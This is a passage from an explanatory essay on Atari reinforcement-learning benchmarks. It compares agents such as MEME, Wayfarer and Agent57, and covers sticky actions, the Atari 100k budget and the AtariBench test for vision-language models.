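MEME scored higher than Wayfarer on six of these seven games, and on eight of the full ten. Lintunen and Machado claim the record for Wayfarer only among agents that learn from one copy of the game at a time, and MEME collected its experience from many copies at once. MEME's settings were also tuned on eight games, five of which are among these ten. Its scores come from separate tests, while Wayfarer's are averages over the last tenth of training, but *Dopamine* found little difference between training and test scores when agents rarely moved at random.

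On *Beam Rider*, Rainbow scored more than three times as many points as Wayfarer. Sticky actions lowered MEME's score on that game at 200 million frames by about a fifth, from 68,535 to 54,395. Rainbow would still be far ahead after a similar drop, so sticky actions are unlikely to explain Wayfarer's low score.

Whether Wayfarer beats the human on *Montezuma's Revenge* depends on whether its five runs are summarized by their mean or their median. The mean is 4,187, below the human's 4,753, and the median is 5,108, above it.

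### Search in a game with noise

Sticky actions can change which learning method makes sense. Lu and colleagues modify PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. PPO normally learns from complete runs from the start of the game. Lu and colleagues' version can return the agent to a state it has visited and play on from there again, which produces a tree of continuations.

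The program then has to decide how good the branching point is. In a deterministic game, it can credit the earlier moves with the best continuation it has found, because the same actions will earn the same points again. The Brute did this too. With sticky actions, the best continuation may simply have been lucky. Suppose that after one move, two attempts earn 10 and 0 points, and that after another move, both earn 7:

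| Earlier move | First attempt | Second attempt | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Taking the best result favours the option with the highest single score. If the attempts differed only because an action arrived late in one of them, the option with the higher average is the better choice. Lu and colleagues therefore use the average on Atari and keep the maximum for deterministic tasks, such as controlling simulated walking bodies.

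After 10 million decisions per game, their method beat ordinary PPO on 34 of the 57 games, lost on 22 and tied on one. A split at least this uneven would happen about one time in seven if neither method were better, so the count by itself is weak evidence of an improvement. The average human-normalised score, leaving out the top and bottom quarters of the results, rose only from 35.7% with PPO to 37.4% with their method.

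Like Go-Explore, the method can return to earlier states, so it may concentrate its practice on difficult moments despite the noise. The final agents played without the search during tests, so returning to earlier states could help them only during training.

### Scores after two hours of play

Scores also depend on the amount of training. Agent57 was designed to master all 57 games eventually, but it can do badly on an easy game with less training. According to Kapturowski and colleagues, it scored 20.3 on *Pong* after 90 billion frames but −15.0 after one billion. The original DQN had reached 20 after only 10 million frames.

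The Atari 100k benchmark, introduced in 2019, allows only 100,000 decisions per game. With a frame skip of 4, that is 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play. It is meant to measure how quickly an agent learns, which matters when experience is hard to collect, as it is for a robot.

Such a small budget limits memorising by trial and error. It covers about 22 complete five-minute games, while the NEAT networks needed 15,000 games to evolve their sequences. Memorising is still possible, especially in games that last only a few seconds for a weak player, and a deterministic game is still easier to learn.

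Kapturowski and colleagues object that the budget encourages researchers to concentrate on games where exploration is easy. Salimans and Chen estimate, for example, that random moves in *Montezuma's Revenge* earn a reward about once in half a million steps. At that rate, an agent that explored at random would have less than a one-in-five chance of seeing any reward in 100,000 steps. A score of zero would then reveal very little about how well the agent learns from rewards.

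Kapturowski and colleagues prefer instead to set a target and count the frames an agent needs to reach it. This keeps the hard games in the test, but the result depends on the target and on noise. With sticky actions, MEME needed 29% more frames to beat the human score on every game than it did without them, and one successful run on *Pitfall!* may have determined whether it reached the target at all.

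### Thirty seconds, whatever happens

Atari games are now also used to test vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests these models on 20 games and gives them a written explanation of the rules. The game pauses until the model returns one to ten actions, each lasting three frames.

Every test lasts 30 seconds of game time, and a new game starts immediately if one ends early. Fu and colleagues chose this rule because, when a test ended with the game, a short instruction to survive could change how long the model played and how much it scored. The prompt could then affect the result as much as the model's ability to judge movement on the screen.

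A fixed time also changes what counts as good play. Suppose that a reckless player earns 100 points in ten seconds and then loses the game, while a careful player earns 200 points in 30 seconds and survives:

| Rule | Reckless player | Careful player |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the game ends, or after 30 seconds | 100 | 200 |
| Play for 30 seconds with immediate restarts | 300 | 200 |

Under the second rule, losing carries almost no penalty, and each restart returns the player to the easiest part of the game. The rule suits a test of quick reactions, but a high score no longer shows that the player can survive.

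The length of the window also depends on a convention. Fu and colleagues count 30 frames as one second, so their 30-second test is 900 frames long. The console draws 60 frames a second, so those frames would take 15 seconds to play on the original game.

Fu and colleagues turn sticky actions off to remove randomness and run each model ten times with different seeds. In the ALE, the seed controls when actions repeat, so changing it should have little or no effect when sticky actions are off. The differences between runs then come mainly from variation in the models' answers, and a model that always gave the same answers could play the same game ten times.

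Memorised action sequences are not much of a concern as long as the models haven't been trained on the test. They receive only the instructions, some recent history and the current screen, so they have no stored sequence to replay. However, a developer who trained a model on these games could exploit the fixed start, and the model would need to memorise only 300 actions for a full test, compared with 3,600 decisions for a five-minute game in the first ALE benchmark.
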